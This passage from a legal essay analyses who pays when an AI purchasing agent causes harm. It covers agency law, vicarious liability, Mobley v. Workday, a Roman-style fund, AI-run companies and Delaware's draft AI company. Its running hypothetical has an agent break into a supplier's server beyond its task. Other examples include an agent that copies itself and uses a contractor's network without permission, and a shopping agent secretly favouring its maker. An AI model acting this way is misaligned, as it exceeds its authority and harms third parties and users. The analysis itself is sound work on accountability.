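Kolt doubts that such pressures would work on an AI agent. A share of the profits motivates a human manager, but a program pursues whatever goal its makers have given it. Designers could make a program care about its own money, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. A program that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. Kolt adds that human agents often do harm out of disloyalty, whereas AI agents often do harm because they are incompetent at an unfamiliar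 task.

The break-in fits neither description, because the agent was competent enough to enter the server and had no interest of its own. If anything, it was too loyal, since it looked for better prices without regard to anyone except the wholesaler. Stronger duties of loyalty would not have protected the supplier and might have made things worse. Kolt accepts the general point and argues that AI agents should also consider people other than their users.

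Monitoring has limits too. Even if speed were no obstacle, human supervisors might be unable to judge work that the agent does better than they do. Other AI agents could monitor it, but Kolt notes that they can fail in the same ways. As for enforcement, a principal can always dismiss a legal agent, and the wholesaler can cancel its subscription, but the same software may keep working for thousands of other customers.

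These objections are strong against relying on legal duties to discipline software, but much weaker against vicarious liability, which puts pressure on a company. A wholesaler that had to pay €2 million would have a strong reason to restrict its agent or change provider, even if financial penalties had no effect on the agent itself. Kolt's own test for allocating liability is based on which companies could have prevented the harm and which have the resources to repair it.

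Desai and Riedl would use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and leave the remedies to engineers. They note that computer scientists already train models to respect chosen values but have largely neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest, which they could learn to include from agency law. They oppose treating software like a human agent, partly because doing so arguably helps people who claim that software is close to being conscious. That is a weak reason to reject vicarious liability, since courts attribute wrongs to companies without assuming they are conscious.

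The technical limits they prefer can stop an agent more reliably than the threat of a lawsuit. But the wholesaler's agent did not use the supplier's interface as intended, so the limits would have had to apply to the agent itself. Victims also get no compensation from technical limits that fail. Liability and technical limits can support each other, because a company that must pay for break-ins will want better limits.

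A bill that US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would make some restrictions of this kind compulsory. According to The Regulatory Review, consumer-facing AI agents would need documented authorisation from the user that is limited in scope and can be withdrawn, and they would have to keep records of their actions. The bill would probably not cover the wholesaler's agent, because it serves a business.

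### Shadow principals

Agency law presumes that a legal agent knows whom it works for. An AI agent follows instructions from several companies at once, and its user can see only some of them. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) calls the companies that design, build and market AI agents "shadow principals" and describes their influence as "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete". Both the provider and the developer in the running case would be shadow principals.

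The Regulatory Review gives the example of a shopping agent whose maker has configured it to favour shops that share revenue with the maker, while the user thinks it is looking for the best offer. A human agent who did this would be taking secret commissions, and the user could sue him. The software owes the user no duty, and it's unclear whether its maker does. Lee would adapt existing duties, such as loyalty, to cover companies that make such agents.

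Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* similarly recommends a duty of loyalty for companies that develop or deploy AI agents for consumers, particularly in fields such as finance and health. Such a duty would solve the shopping agent problem, and it avoids Kolt's objections because a company can owe a duty and pay for breaking it. It would not help the supplier, because nobody in the case owes the supplier loyalty. Lee's idea would help the supplier more if courts also treated a shadow principal as a principal when an outsider is harmed. The provider would then have to pay for the agent's wrongs alongside the wholesaler.

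Some critics think the analogy to legal agents is misleading. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, warns that people who hear the word "agent" may assume the software owes them loyalty. But the provider's instructions usually override the user's, often for good safety reasons, and the terms of service may limit what the user can claim. The paper also argues that an AI agent cannot be a subagent (a legal agent appointed by another legal agent) because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal.

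This objection defeats the claim that AI agents already owe duties to their users, but it does not show that companies should escape liability to strangers, and the paper does not argue that they should. The paper's example is a literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to offer a new author's book to publishers. LitAI would be the author's legal agent and would take full responsibility for what its software does. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) also suggests that the company supplying a transactional AI agent could be the customer's legal agent. This reading avoids the Restatement's objection to software because the company is already a legal person.

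### Mobley v. Workday

An American court has accepted a similar argument about a software company. Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen applications. He alleges that the company discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday was not his prospective employer, but the federal discrimination statutes apply to employers' agents as well as to employers.

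In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the case against Workday to continue. As Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, she found it plausible that employers had delegated their traditional task of rejecting or advancing candidates to Workday, which could make Workday their agent. She rejected the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates.

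In *Mobley*, the alleged legal agent is Workday, a company that can owe duties and pay damages. The case therefore did not decide that AI can be a legal agent, though commentators sometimes cite it that way. According to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024), the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and kept those based on disparate impact. Under that theory, a hiring practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody meant it to, so the case does not depend on what the software intended.

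A later ruling in the case, on 22 June 2026, dealt with claims under California law. Workday argued that its liability as an agent must depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the judge disagreed. She followed a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court and held that an agent of this kind is directly liable for the regulated activities it carries out on an employer's behalf. Under this ruling, an applicant can sue the vendor without first proving a case against each employer.

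No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could choose to join, and more than 15,000 did. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday could later try to show that the applicants' situations were too different for a collective action. On 10 November 2026 the company asked the judge to break up the group and to refuse wider class actions on race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

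Workday describes itself in these filings as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Divided control can help a defendant in this way even after a court accepts that it may be an agent, because every company in the chain can say that another one made the important choice.

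*Mobley* would help the supplier only a little, because the judge was interpreting discrimination statutes that mention agents, and no such statute covers damaged servers. But the case suggests a better use of agency law than treating software as an employee. A court can ask which company took over a task that a person used to perform, and whether that company should answer for how it performed it.

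### Who pays for the damaged server?

If a court or legislature did apply vicarious liability to the wholesaler's agent, the supplier would have to show that the break-in was part of the agent's work. An employer is liable only for wrongs within the scope of employment, and the wholesaler would reply that it had asked only for stock.

That reply is weaker than it sounds. In an 1862 English case, a London bus company had forbidden its drivers to race or obstruct other buses. One driver pulled across a rival's bus to reach the passengers first and overturned it. The company was liable because he was doing his job, though in a forbidden way. The wholesaler had not even forbidden break-ins. Instructions always leave such gaps, and Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, note that lawyers and computer scientists both recognise the problem.

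An employee leaves the scope of employment by pursuing a purpose of their own. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who published his colleagues' payroll data, because he was pursuing a grudge against the company. The purchasing agent, by contrast, broke into the server to compare prices, which is an ordinary part of buying, so the break-in was probably within its task.

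The answer could change if the agent had damaged the server by following instructions an attacker had hidden in a web page, because it would then have been serving the attacker's purpose. A court might also find a break-in too unusual to count as a risk of the wholesaler's business, although that is harder to justify now that OpenAI has disclosed its agent's intrusion into Hugging Face.

Even if the agent resembles an employee, it isn't obvious whose. The closest precedent may be a 1946 House of Lords case in which a harbour authority in Liverpool hired out a crane with its driver to a firm loading a ship. The firm told the driver what to lift, but not how to operate the crane, and he carelessly injured a man. The Lords held the harbour authority liable because it still controlled how he worked. Under the hire contract, he counted as the firm's employee, but this did not settle who had to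 pay the victim.

The wholesaler is in much the same position as the firm that hired the crane. It chose what to buy, while the provider determined how the agent would search, which tools it could use and when it would stop. On this reasoning, the provider would be liable for the €2 million, even if its terms of service made the wholesaler responsible. If the wholesaler had chosen the tools itself or removed the provider's restrictions, it would have more control. English courts can hold two employers vicariously liable for the same employee, and holding both the provider and the wholesaler liable may be the best solution here.

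The developer is less directly involved, much like a school that trained the crane driver, and a school is not liable for its former students' accidents. But a developer that still runs the model has more control than a school has over its graduates, because it can change the model overnight. If the developer noticed that the model tended to break into servers and did nothing about it, the supplier would have a good negligence claim against it. Vicarious liability would be harder to justify unless the developer also controlled the particular job.

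| Approach | Wholesaler | Provider | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Pays if careless | Pays if careless | Pays if careless |
| Agent treated as the wholesaler's employee | Pays even if careful | Pays if careless | Pays if careless |
| Agent treated as a worker lent by the provider | Pays even if careful, if it shared control | Pays even if careful | Pays if careless |
| Provider treated as the wholesaler's legal agent | Usually pays only if careless | Pays for its own wrong | Pays if careless |

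If the provider is the wholesaler's legal agent, the wholesaler would usually not be vicariously liable, because the provider is an independent contractor. The supplier would also have to prove that the provider committed a wrong. If the only wrong is the break-in, a court would have to decide whether to attribute it to the provider.

The result would also vary between countries. German law lets an employer avoid liability by proving that it selected and supervised the employee carefully. If a German court extended this rule to AI agents, the supplier would not have to prove that the wholesaler was careless, but a well-organised wholesaler could avoid liability by proving that it was careful.

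The most useful rule for the supplier would make the wholesaler and the provider each liable for the full amount. The EU's product directive does this with the provider and the developer when an individual claims. The supplier would not have to find out which company caused the break-in, and it would still recover its €2 million if one of them could not pay. The two companies could then divide the cost under their own contract.

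## How would a limited legal person for AI agents work?

The capacities of a limited legal person matter more than what the law calls it. Making an AI agent a legal person would do little for the supplier with the damaged server unless the agent could be sued and had assets to pay damages.

The main designs differ in how much an agent could do in its own name. The most modest places only duties on the agent, while the most ambitious lets AI systems run a new kind of company. None of them requires proof that the agent is conscious.

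### A bundle of separable capacities

Lawyers often describe legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations. According to the Law Commission, a legal person can usually own property, make contracts, owe obligations, and sue and be sued in its own name. Many legal persons can also be punished. The bundle varies between legal persons. For example, a court can fine a company but can't imprison it.

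The law can also grant these capacities one at a time. A five-year-old can inherit money but usually can't make a binding contract to spend it. A legal status achieves very little without such capacities. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had given "citizenship" to a robot called Sophia, which some commentators saw as publicity. It would not have helped anyone the robot injured unless the robot could also own property and be sued.

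Supporters of legal personhood for AI agents often point out that the law made companies and rivers persons because it was useful, a history that Baeyaert traces in *Beyond Personhood* (2025). But if a company needs no intelligence to qualify, an agent's intelligence is no reason to grant it the status. Supporters have to show that a particular capacity would be useful.

### Solum's software trustee

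In 1972 the American law professor Christopher Stone argued that trees should be able to have their interests represented in court, and asked in a footnote whether the same might apply to computers. Solum (1992) gave the question its first thorough treatment in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*. He considered whether a program could serve as a trustee separately from whether an AI could claim constitutional rights for its own sake.

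Solum imagined the change happening gradually. At first, a program helps a human trustee invest and keep records. It invests better than people do, so those who set up trusts start requiring the trustee to follow its advice, and one human nominally runs thousands of trusts. Finally, someone setting up a trust leaves out the human to save the fee or avoid the risk of embezzlement. The wholesaler's purchasing agent is already at the middle stage, since it does the buying while a company remains legally responsible.

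One objection is that a trustee who invests carelessly must compensate the trust, and a program has no money. Solum answered that the program could be insured, perhaps for less than a human. He accepted that insurers may refuse to cover intentional wrongdoing, but thought this mattered little for a program that was incapable of stealing. He allowed in a footnote that a more intelligent program might commit a crime on its own initiative, for example by collecting inside information from other AIs. The break-in at the supplier's server is that kind of case, and an insurer might well call it intentional.

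Another objection is that programs may lack the judgment a trustee needs. Solum borrowed an example of a trust whose terms require investment in Imperial Russian bonds. After the revolution, a human trustee would ask a court for permission to stop, but a program might keep buying because the prices were low. He considered letting programs manage only simple trusts, with a human taking over when something unexpected happened. He thought the program would still be the real trustee until then. But he would not have allowed the arrangement if an unexpected lawsuit would leave the trust with nobody able to handle it.

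Solum also discussed an older doubt, raised by the legal theorist John Chipman Gray, about the point of imposing a duty on a thing that can't understand it. Solum replied that making a tree liable for damage from a falling branch would induce somebody to call the tree trimmers. This only works if that person loses something when the tree has to pay. Liability for an AI agent also depends on a person losing something, unless the agent itself responds to the loss.

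### The Law Commission's list of choices

In its 2025 paper, the Law Commission described legal personality for AI as a "perhaps radical" option. It suggested that personality might fill gaps in liability, encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and give AI systems themselves a reason to be safe. But personality might also shield developers from reasonable accountability, and it would be complicated to let an AI system hold enough assets to make a claim against it worthwhile.

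The innovation argument and the worry about a liability shield are about the same effect. A developer that no longer has to pay for certain accidents may build more, but somebody else bears the cost. Whether this is a good bargain depends on who bears the cost and whether they had any say in it.

A legislature would also have to decide which systems qualify. The Commission thought that a spam filter should not qualify, but was less sure about AI agents. It noted that theorists have suggested autonomy, awareness and intentionality as criteria. Awareness is an odd criterion if the purpose is to pay claims, because a fund doesn't need awareness to do that.

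If an AI person had owners with limited liability, the Commission would probably expect safeguards like those for English companies, which must register, name their directors and the people who control them, and file annual accounts. An AI person without owners would need some form of identification, similar to people's national insurance numbers. Criminal courts would need a penalty they could impose on either kind. The courts would still have to choose a standard of care for AI systems.

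In *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, the Law Commission was not sure that any AI system in 2025 was "sufficiently advanced" to warrant legal personality. AI agents have become much more capable since then, but the Commission did not say how much capability would be enough. The paper's announcement describes it as a way to start discussion and says it contains no proposals for reform. A pending project on product liability will consider AI.

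### Duties without personality

The most limited form of legal personhood gives an AI agent only duties. Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors propose this in an article on "law-following AI", which The Regulatory Review summarises. They want developers to design agents for high-stakes work to refuse to break the law, even when breaking it would help the user. Such an agent would identify the applicable law, keep track of changes and ask for help in difficult cases. Since AI systems can already reason about laws written in ordinary language, programmers would not have to translate every rule into code.

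The proposal would place legal duties directly on the agent without necessarily making it a person. Legislatures already come close to doing this, although it sounds contradictory if only persons can have duties. Kolt points out that California's and New York's laws on the most advanced AI models refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. In his view, AI agents are becoming subjects of law in practice, because their actions either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status.

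This design provides no new defendant and no assets to pay damages. The supplier would still have to sue the wholesaler, the provider or the developer, and if they could not pay, the supplier would bear the loss. The design's main benefit is prevention. A law-following purchasing agent would recognise that bypassing a login page was probably a crime, and would look for prices elsewhere.

Limited legal personhood could also help with vicarious liability, which requires a wrong. Software can't commit a wrong if it has no legal duties. If a statute gave the agent a duty not to damage other people's servers, a breach of that duty would be a wrong that a court could attribute to a company, although the statute would still have to specify which company.

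The design works best where the law is clear. It is less clear, for example, whether an agent may lawfully copy a public price list from a website whose terms forbid automated copying. The answer may depend on the country, the type of data and whether the terms are binding. Consulting a human every time would make the agent slow, but it would sometimes be wrong if it decided for itself.

### A fund modelled on the Roman peculium

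A second design backs the agent with money that the agent does not own. It is modelled on the Roman *peculium*, a set of assets that a master allowed a slave to manage. These might include cash, stock, a shop or even other slaves. The slave could trade with the assets, but the master still legally owned them and could take them back.

If the slave then failed to pay for goods, the seller could sue the master for up to the value of the *peculium*. The master could first deduct whatever the slave owed him. Assets that the master had withdrawn to cheat the creditors still counted toward that value, and he also had to give up any profit he had personally received from the deal. Otherwise, the seller could not claim the rest of his fortune.

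The Italian legal scholar Ugo Pagallo proposed a "digital peculium" in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). It would assure people who dealt with a robot that there was money to meet its obligations, and assure the robot's owner that its decisions could not ruin the owner. Existing law offers no such compromise, because the wholesaler owes everything on its agent's contract under the instrument theory and may owe nothing under the authority theory.

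Roman law did not always limit a master's liability for his slave's deals. A master was liable in full if he had authorised the particular deal, or if he had appointed the slave to manage a business and the deal fell within that appointment. He could restrict what the manager was allowed to do, but the jurist Ulpian required him to post the restriction in front of the shop, in clear letters that people could read from the ground.

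The wholesaler's agent resembles an appointed manager more than a slave who trades on his own account, because the wholesaler gave it the job of buying stock. Under the Roman approach, the wholesaler would owe the full €400,000 unless it had published the €50,000 limit. A modern fund that capped the owner's liability in every case would therefore protect owners more than the Roman approach did.

The cap also didn't apply to wrongs. If a slave committed one, the master had to pay or hand over the slave. The supplier would get little from the second option, since the wholesaler could only hand over its subscription to a program that thousands of other companies also use. To help the supplier, a legislature would have to depart from Roman law and make the fund cover damage.

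In a modern version, the deployer would probably supply the fund, although a statute could make the provider contribute. The claimant would sue the deployer or any manager of the fund, not the agent. If the fund ran out, the claimant would bear the rest of the loss unless it could show that a company had authorised the act or been careless.

### Teubner's partial legal capacity

The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner thinks full legal personality goes too far, because software agents do business for people and companies, not for themselves. In *Digital Personhood?* (2018), he proposed giving these agents only the capacities their work requires. A purchasing agent could make contracts on the wholesaler's behalf but would not own anything.

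German law already lets a ten-year-old make contracts as someone else's legal agent, even though the child can't make most contracts alone, because the contract binds the principal and not the child. Teubner's partial capacity would let software act in the same role, which would remove the objection that an AI agent can't be a legal agent because it isn't a person.

For harm, Teubner rejects a single rule. With Anna Beckers, in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he matches the rule to the way the harm came about:

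- **Autonomous action.** If an AI agent makes a wrongful decision by itself, the company that uses it pays, as an employer pays for an employee. The company can't escape liability by proving that it was careful.
- **Human-machine association.** Sometimes people and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. The law would then treat the act as that of the association, and the enterprise behind it would pay.
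- **Networks.** If many interconnected systems cause harm together and nobody can identify the one responsible, a fund pays. The industry would have to finance it.

The break-in looks like autonomous action, so the wholesaler would owe the supplier the full €2 million. Suppose instead that one of the wholesaler's buyers had spent the morning exchanging suggestions with the agent, and the plan to enter the server had emerged from that exchange. That would be an association, and the supplier would not have to prove which of them had the idea. If the server had crashed because 3,000 purchasing agents from different companies checked the same price at the same moment, the fund would pay, even though each request was harmless.

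The agent has no assets in any of these cases, so the money comes from its user, the enterprise or the industry. The claimant loses out if the user or enterprise is insolvent, or if the fund is too small. The network rule is the most useful addition to existing law, because neither product liability nor agency law works well when no single agent did anything wrong.

But the boundaries between the rules would cause disputes. The wholesaler would have an incentive to claim that the harm came from a network, since the industry fund would then pay, and the supplier might need an expert to prove otherwise. Partial capacity is also probably unnecessary for the liability rules, because a statute could make the user pay for any act of its agent that would have been wrongful if a human had done it.

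### An AI agent inside an ordinary company

In a series of articles that began in 2014, the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that software could obtain most of the benefits of legal personality without any reform. He relied on the limited liability company, or LLC, an American type of company whose owners, called members, can decide by contract how to run it. His method has four steps:

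1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement under which it will do whatever an AI system decides.
3. The person transfers money, and perhaps the system itself, to the LLC.
4. The person resigns, which leaves a company that has no members but still has a binding agreement to follow the AI.

The company is the legal person, so the AI system doesn't need to be one. The company can hold a bank account, sign a lease and appear in court, while the AI system makes all of the company's decisions.

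The main objection is to the last step. Under the model statute for LLCs, a company dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern replied that this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can replace. Critics such as Matthew Scherer answered that the whole statute is written on the assumption that an LLC has members, and that a court would not let a contract override that assumption. The critics' reading seems more natural, because few judges would be eager to recognise a company without members.

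Other company forms are less flexible. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. An LLC doesn't need a board of directors, so this rule doesn't block Bayern's method. The simplest version of the method also avoids his disputed step, because a human can remain the only member and let an AI agent make the decisions.

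Both versions face the objection that company law relies on managers who owe duties. Rhee (2026) argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that an AI manager is a "nonstarter" if it can't fulfil them. He suggests that owners could contract for such duties, approve certain decisions themselves, monitor the AI and keep the power to remove it. These precautions are sensible and could make the version with a human member workable, but they all require an owner, which counts against the version without a human member.

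The founder supplies the LLC's assets, and a claimant sues the LLC. The claimant can normally recover no more than the LLC has, and a company without members has no current owner a court could order to pay. The claimant might still sue the founder for carelessly setting up a dangerous business. Finding the founder could be difficult, because Delaware's public certificate of formation need only identify the LLC's registered office and the representative who accepts legal documents for it.

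Bayern's design solves a problem that property and agency law leave open, because the software could keep holding assets and honouring contracts after its founder died or lost interest. This helps founders more than victims. Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, expected criminals to benefit most and called for a ban on companies run by algorithms.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues disagree with LoPucki. They think a company designed for AI managers, which they call an "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, would make both AI agents and the people behind them easier to control.

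They start from the problem that it may be impossible to tell which AI agent did something. In their example, someone lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults AI systems from other companies, which bring in still others. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these systems has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Several of the systems no longer exist, and nobody admits to sending the one that authorised the connection.

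The article describes two kinds of identity that the law might need to establish. "Thin" identity connects an AI system's action to a human being. "Thick" identity distinguishes one AI agent from another by sorting the copies and helpers into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals. Courts need thin identity to hold a human liable, and they would need thick identity to punish the agent itself, since penalizing the wrong system deters nobody. The article compares such a mistake to punishing one twin for everything her sister does.

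#### Keys, limits and owners

An A-corp could own property, make contracts and take part in lawsuits in its own name. To provide the thin identity, it would need identifiable human owners, and changes of ownership would take effect only once they were in a public record.

The owner would give a secret digital key to an AI system that acts as manager. The manager could then give other systems limited permissions, letting one only read network settings and another spend up to $100. Anything an AI system did with the A-corp's credentials would count as the A-corp's own act, even if the system had exceeded its role.

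A public registry could also show what each key allows. If the wholesaler's agent worked through an A-corp with a registered limit of €50,000, the seller's computer would check the €400,000 order against that limit and reject it. The registry would serve the same purpose as Ulpian's notice in front of the shop. It would prevent the dispute over apparent authority, but it would also reveal the limit to sellers.

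#### Discipline through property

The A-corp is meant to produce thick identity without anyone having to inspect the software's internals. Whatever goal an AI agent pursues, it needs money and computing power, and the A-corp would hold both. If the A-corp does harm, a court can take some of its assets, leaving the managing system with fewer resources to pursue its goals. A competent managing system should therefore avoid causing harm, even if it places no value on obeying the law.

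The manager would also have reason to be careful about sharing control. If it gave full permissions to a system with different goals, that system could spend the A-corp's money on its own projects or make the A-corp liable for a crime. A-corps whose managers chose badly would go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to act like single agents with stable goals, whose behavior the law could then influence through fines and damages.

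They argue that holding humans liable is not enough, because a careful owner may have been unable to predict or prevent what the agent did. They compare this to a legal system that could hold Walmart liable for an employee's violent crime but could do nothing to the employee. The comparison shows why someone might want to penalise the agent itself, but we would still need evidence that losing money would change an AI agent's behaviour.

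#### Limited liability and strangers

The owners of an A-corp would have limited liability by default, so they could usually lose no more than they had invested. They would still be liable for their own carelessness and for harmful acts they had ordered. A court could also "pierce the corporate veil" and make them pay the A-corp's debts if they had given it too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud.

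Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly as an incentive for people to use A-corps. But they say voluntary use would not be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had the chance to check its credentials. They would eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps when dealing with the public, and require businesses to verify them. Once A-corps are compulsory, owners no longer need an incentive, so this argument for limited liability no longer applies. Arbel and colleagues accept that experience might justify more liability for owners, or even unlimited liability.

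Baeyaert would keep ultimate liability with humans and give AI systems at most a limited status that depends on the context. An A-corp with unlimited liability would come close to this. It would keep the registry, the keys and the named owners, the parts of the proposal most useful to a victim, but would not protect the owners' other assets.

### The €2 million claim with €150,000 behind it

Suppose the wholesaler sets aside €150,000 for its purchasing agent and none of the three companies was careless. Under existing law, the supplier would probably recover nothing for its server.

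A modern *peculium* that covered damage would give the supplier up to €150,000, or 7.5% of its loss. But the other victims might want the same money. If the agent paid eight times the usual price for the stock, enforcing the contract would be worth €350,000 to the seller. Dividing the fund in proportion to the claims would give this result:

| Claimant | Claim | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier with the damaged server | €2,000,000 | about €127,500 |
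| Seller with the contract | €350,000 | about €22,300 |
| Customer with the deleted files | €3,000 | about €190 |

The Romans usually paid creditors in the order they won judgments against the master, instead of dividing the money in this way. That would favour the seller, who only has to produce a contract. If the wholesaler had lent €40,000 to the agent's fund, it could also have deducted that amount before the other creditors were paid. But a master who knew that the slave was trading with the *peculium* could lose this priority and have to share the trading stock with the other creditors. A modern statute should apply that rule to every deployer, since a company can't plausibly claim that it didn't know what its purchasing agent was for.

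If the wholesaler had put the same €150,000 into an A-corp, the registry would have stopped the oversized order, so the seller would have no claim. The supplier could sue the A-corp by name, but would have to show that the A-corp had committed a wrong. The supplier might then receive nearly all of the €150,000, leaving about €225 for the customer.

The supplier might also have trouble proving that the A-corp was responsible. Arbel and colleagues say that an A-corp legally acts only when its certificate is used. This rule suits contracts and payments, where the other side can ask for the certificate, but an agent that breaks into a server is unlikely to present one. The A-corp's records might show which system it had sent to look for prices. But unless a statute made that system's unsigned acts count as the A-corp's own, the A-corp could avoid liability for the conduct that most needs a remedy.

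Even if the supplier succeeded, about €1.85 million of its loss would remain. The supplier could ask a court to pierce the veil because the A-corp had too little capital. But the proposal sets no minimum, and the wholesaler would answer that €150,000 was three times the largest order the agent could place. American courts can be reluctant to pierce the veil on such grounds. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man injured by a taxi sued the owner of ten companies, each of which had only one or two taxis and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that minimum insurance alone did not make the owner personally liable. A company with ten AI agents could similarly put each one into a separate A-corp.

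Compared with existing law, the A-corp therefore gains the supplier up to €150,000 without requiring proof that any company was careless. But if courts treated the agent as the wholesaler's employee, or applied Teubner's rule for autonomous action, the wholesaler would owe the full €2 million, even though those rules give the agent fewer capacities than the A-corp does.

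## What would Delaware's AI company change, and why do other states forbid AI personhood?

Officials in Delaware want to try out a company that resembles the A-corp. A draft bill of 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), has not yet been introduced. It would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, whose manager is an AI agent. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny personhood to AI. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because Delaware's plan treats the company as the legal person, not the software that runs it.

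An AIC would let the supplier with the damaged server sue the company without proving that any human was careless. In exchange, the draft restricts claims against the company's owner, but it is unclear how much, because one section protects the owner from the company's debts and another requires the owner to keep replenishing the company's funds.

### One member and an AI manager

An AIC has exactly one owner, called the member, which chooses an AI agent as manager to run the business. The company can sue and be sued in its own name and can do whatever its stated purpose requires, except banking.

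Under the draft, the manager is "an agent of the AIC", so the software would be a legal agent. The Restatement requires a legal agent to be a person, so the drafters defined "person" to include an AI agent where the act refers to the manager.

An A-corp might avoid liability for a break-in that its software never signed. But an AIC would probably be liable for what its manager did in the course of its work, signed or not, just as a company is liable for what an employee does on the job.

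The manager must also document every action in a signed record. These records would be excellent evidence, but the draft sets no specific penalty for failing to keep them. A member could argue that record-keeping is a formality, and failure to observe formalities is not by itself a reason to make the member pay. Officials could shut the AIC down for breaking the rule, but that would protect future victims more than someone already harmed.

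Rhee objected to AI managers because company law relies on managers who owe duties. The draft places the duties of loyalty and care on the member instead. But only the member may bring a case in the AIC's name to enforce its rights, so enforcing those duties against a careless member would require the member to sue itself. The same rule contradicts some public accounts of the plan. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) says that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction", but under the June text the agent would need the member to start the case.

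A victim could at least find out whom to sue. The AIC's public certificate must name the member, which an ordinary Delaware LLC's certificate need not do, and the AIC needs a registered agent with a staffed office in the state. But the member can be an LLC whose owners are not on any public record. This is likely to be common because only Delaware entities may apply to join the trial, so an individual who wanted an AIC would first have to form another company to own it.

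### A trial of 30 months

AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some rules for participants. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could run for up to 24 months. Applicants could ask for exemptions from particular state rules, but the agency responsible for a rule could refuse. Criminal law and consumer protection law would apply in full.

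A committee with ten voting members would decide which applicants to admit to the programme, and nobody could appeal against that decision. The Secretary of State would chair the committee, appoint two of its members, run the programme from day to day and set the minimum capital. The Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court would also have seats, though either could send someone else.

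Before dealing with another business, an AIC would have to disclose that it is part of a temporary trial, that the state does not endorse it, that its owner has a liability shield, and where to complain. In the running case, only the seller would receive this warning, because the supplier and its customer never agreed to deal with the agent. The applicant must describe in its application the risks that such outsiders face, but they would not normally see the application.

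The draft may also prevent AICs from dealing with consumers. An AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", defined as an entity, and the definition of "entity" excludes individuals. Read literally, this would stop an AIC from selling software to an individual. The drafters may not have intended this, since the required disclosures include where counterparties can take consumer complaints.

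### What the AI agent is presumed to know and intend

Section 81-103 addresses whose knowledge counts when software makes a deal by itself, a question the Singapore court left open in *Quoine*. The AI agent and the AIC are both presumed to know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training.

"Can derive" is a very broad test. Suppose an AIC had sold ether at 250 times the market price. Its agent could have worked out that the buyer had made a mistake, so the AIC would be presumed to have known, even if the agent never considered the matter. A human trader who hadn't considered it would often be in a better position. The presumption would also become stricter each time the developer improved the model, because a more capable model can derive more facts.

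It is unclear whether an AIC could rebut the presumption. The word "presumed" suggests that it could, but another subsection describes the same rule as one under which a person "is deemed to know" the fact, and lawyers usually treat a deemed fact as settled.

The draft also presumes that the agent intends its actions and any consequences that an "ordinarily prudent individual" could reasonably foresee. Ayres and Balkin proposed nearly the same rule. The draft defines an individual as a living human being, so the test is what a human could foresee. A sensible person would foresee that bypassing a password and interfering with a stranger's server might damage it. The supplier could therefore present the break-in as an intentional wrong by the AIC without showing what the agent was "thinking" or that the wholesaler had been careless.

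A rule that presumes intention could make it harder to insure the AIC against the accidents that matter most, because insurers often exclude intentional harm. The presumption would also probably fail in a criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell a jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts, because the prosecution must prove intention.

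The presumptions apply to the agent and the AIC but not to the member, who owns the company. They make it easier to win against the company, but a claimant who wants the owner's money has to prove separately what the owner knew.

### When the member has to pay

The member's position depends on several provisions, which a court would have to take in turn.

1. **The general rule.** The AIC's debts belong only to the AIC. The member does not owe them "solely by reason of being or acting as a member".
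2. **The shield against agency law.** Under section 81-303(c), a claimant cannot make the member pay on the ground that the AIC was the member's instrument, or "under principles of agency law", if the AIC was adequately capitalised when it acted. This blocks both the instrument theory and vicarious liability.
3. **Fraud and lawbreaking.** The shield fails if the member used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law".
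4. **Business outside the stated purpose.** It also fails if the member caused or allowed such business and knew, or should have known, that it was outside the purpose.
5. **The member's own conduct.** Other law can still make members liable for what they did themselves. A wholesaler that carelessly gave its agent too much access would have to pay as it does now.

The provider and the developer get no protection unless one of them is the member.

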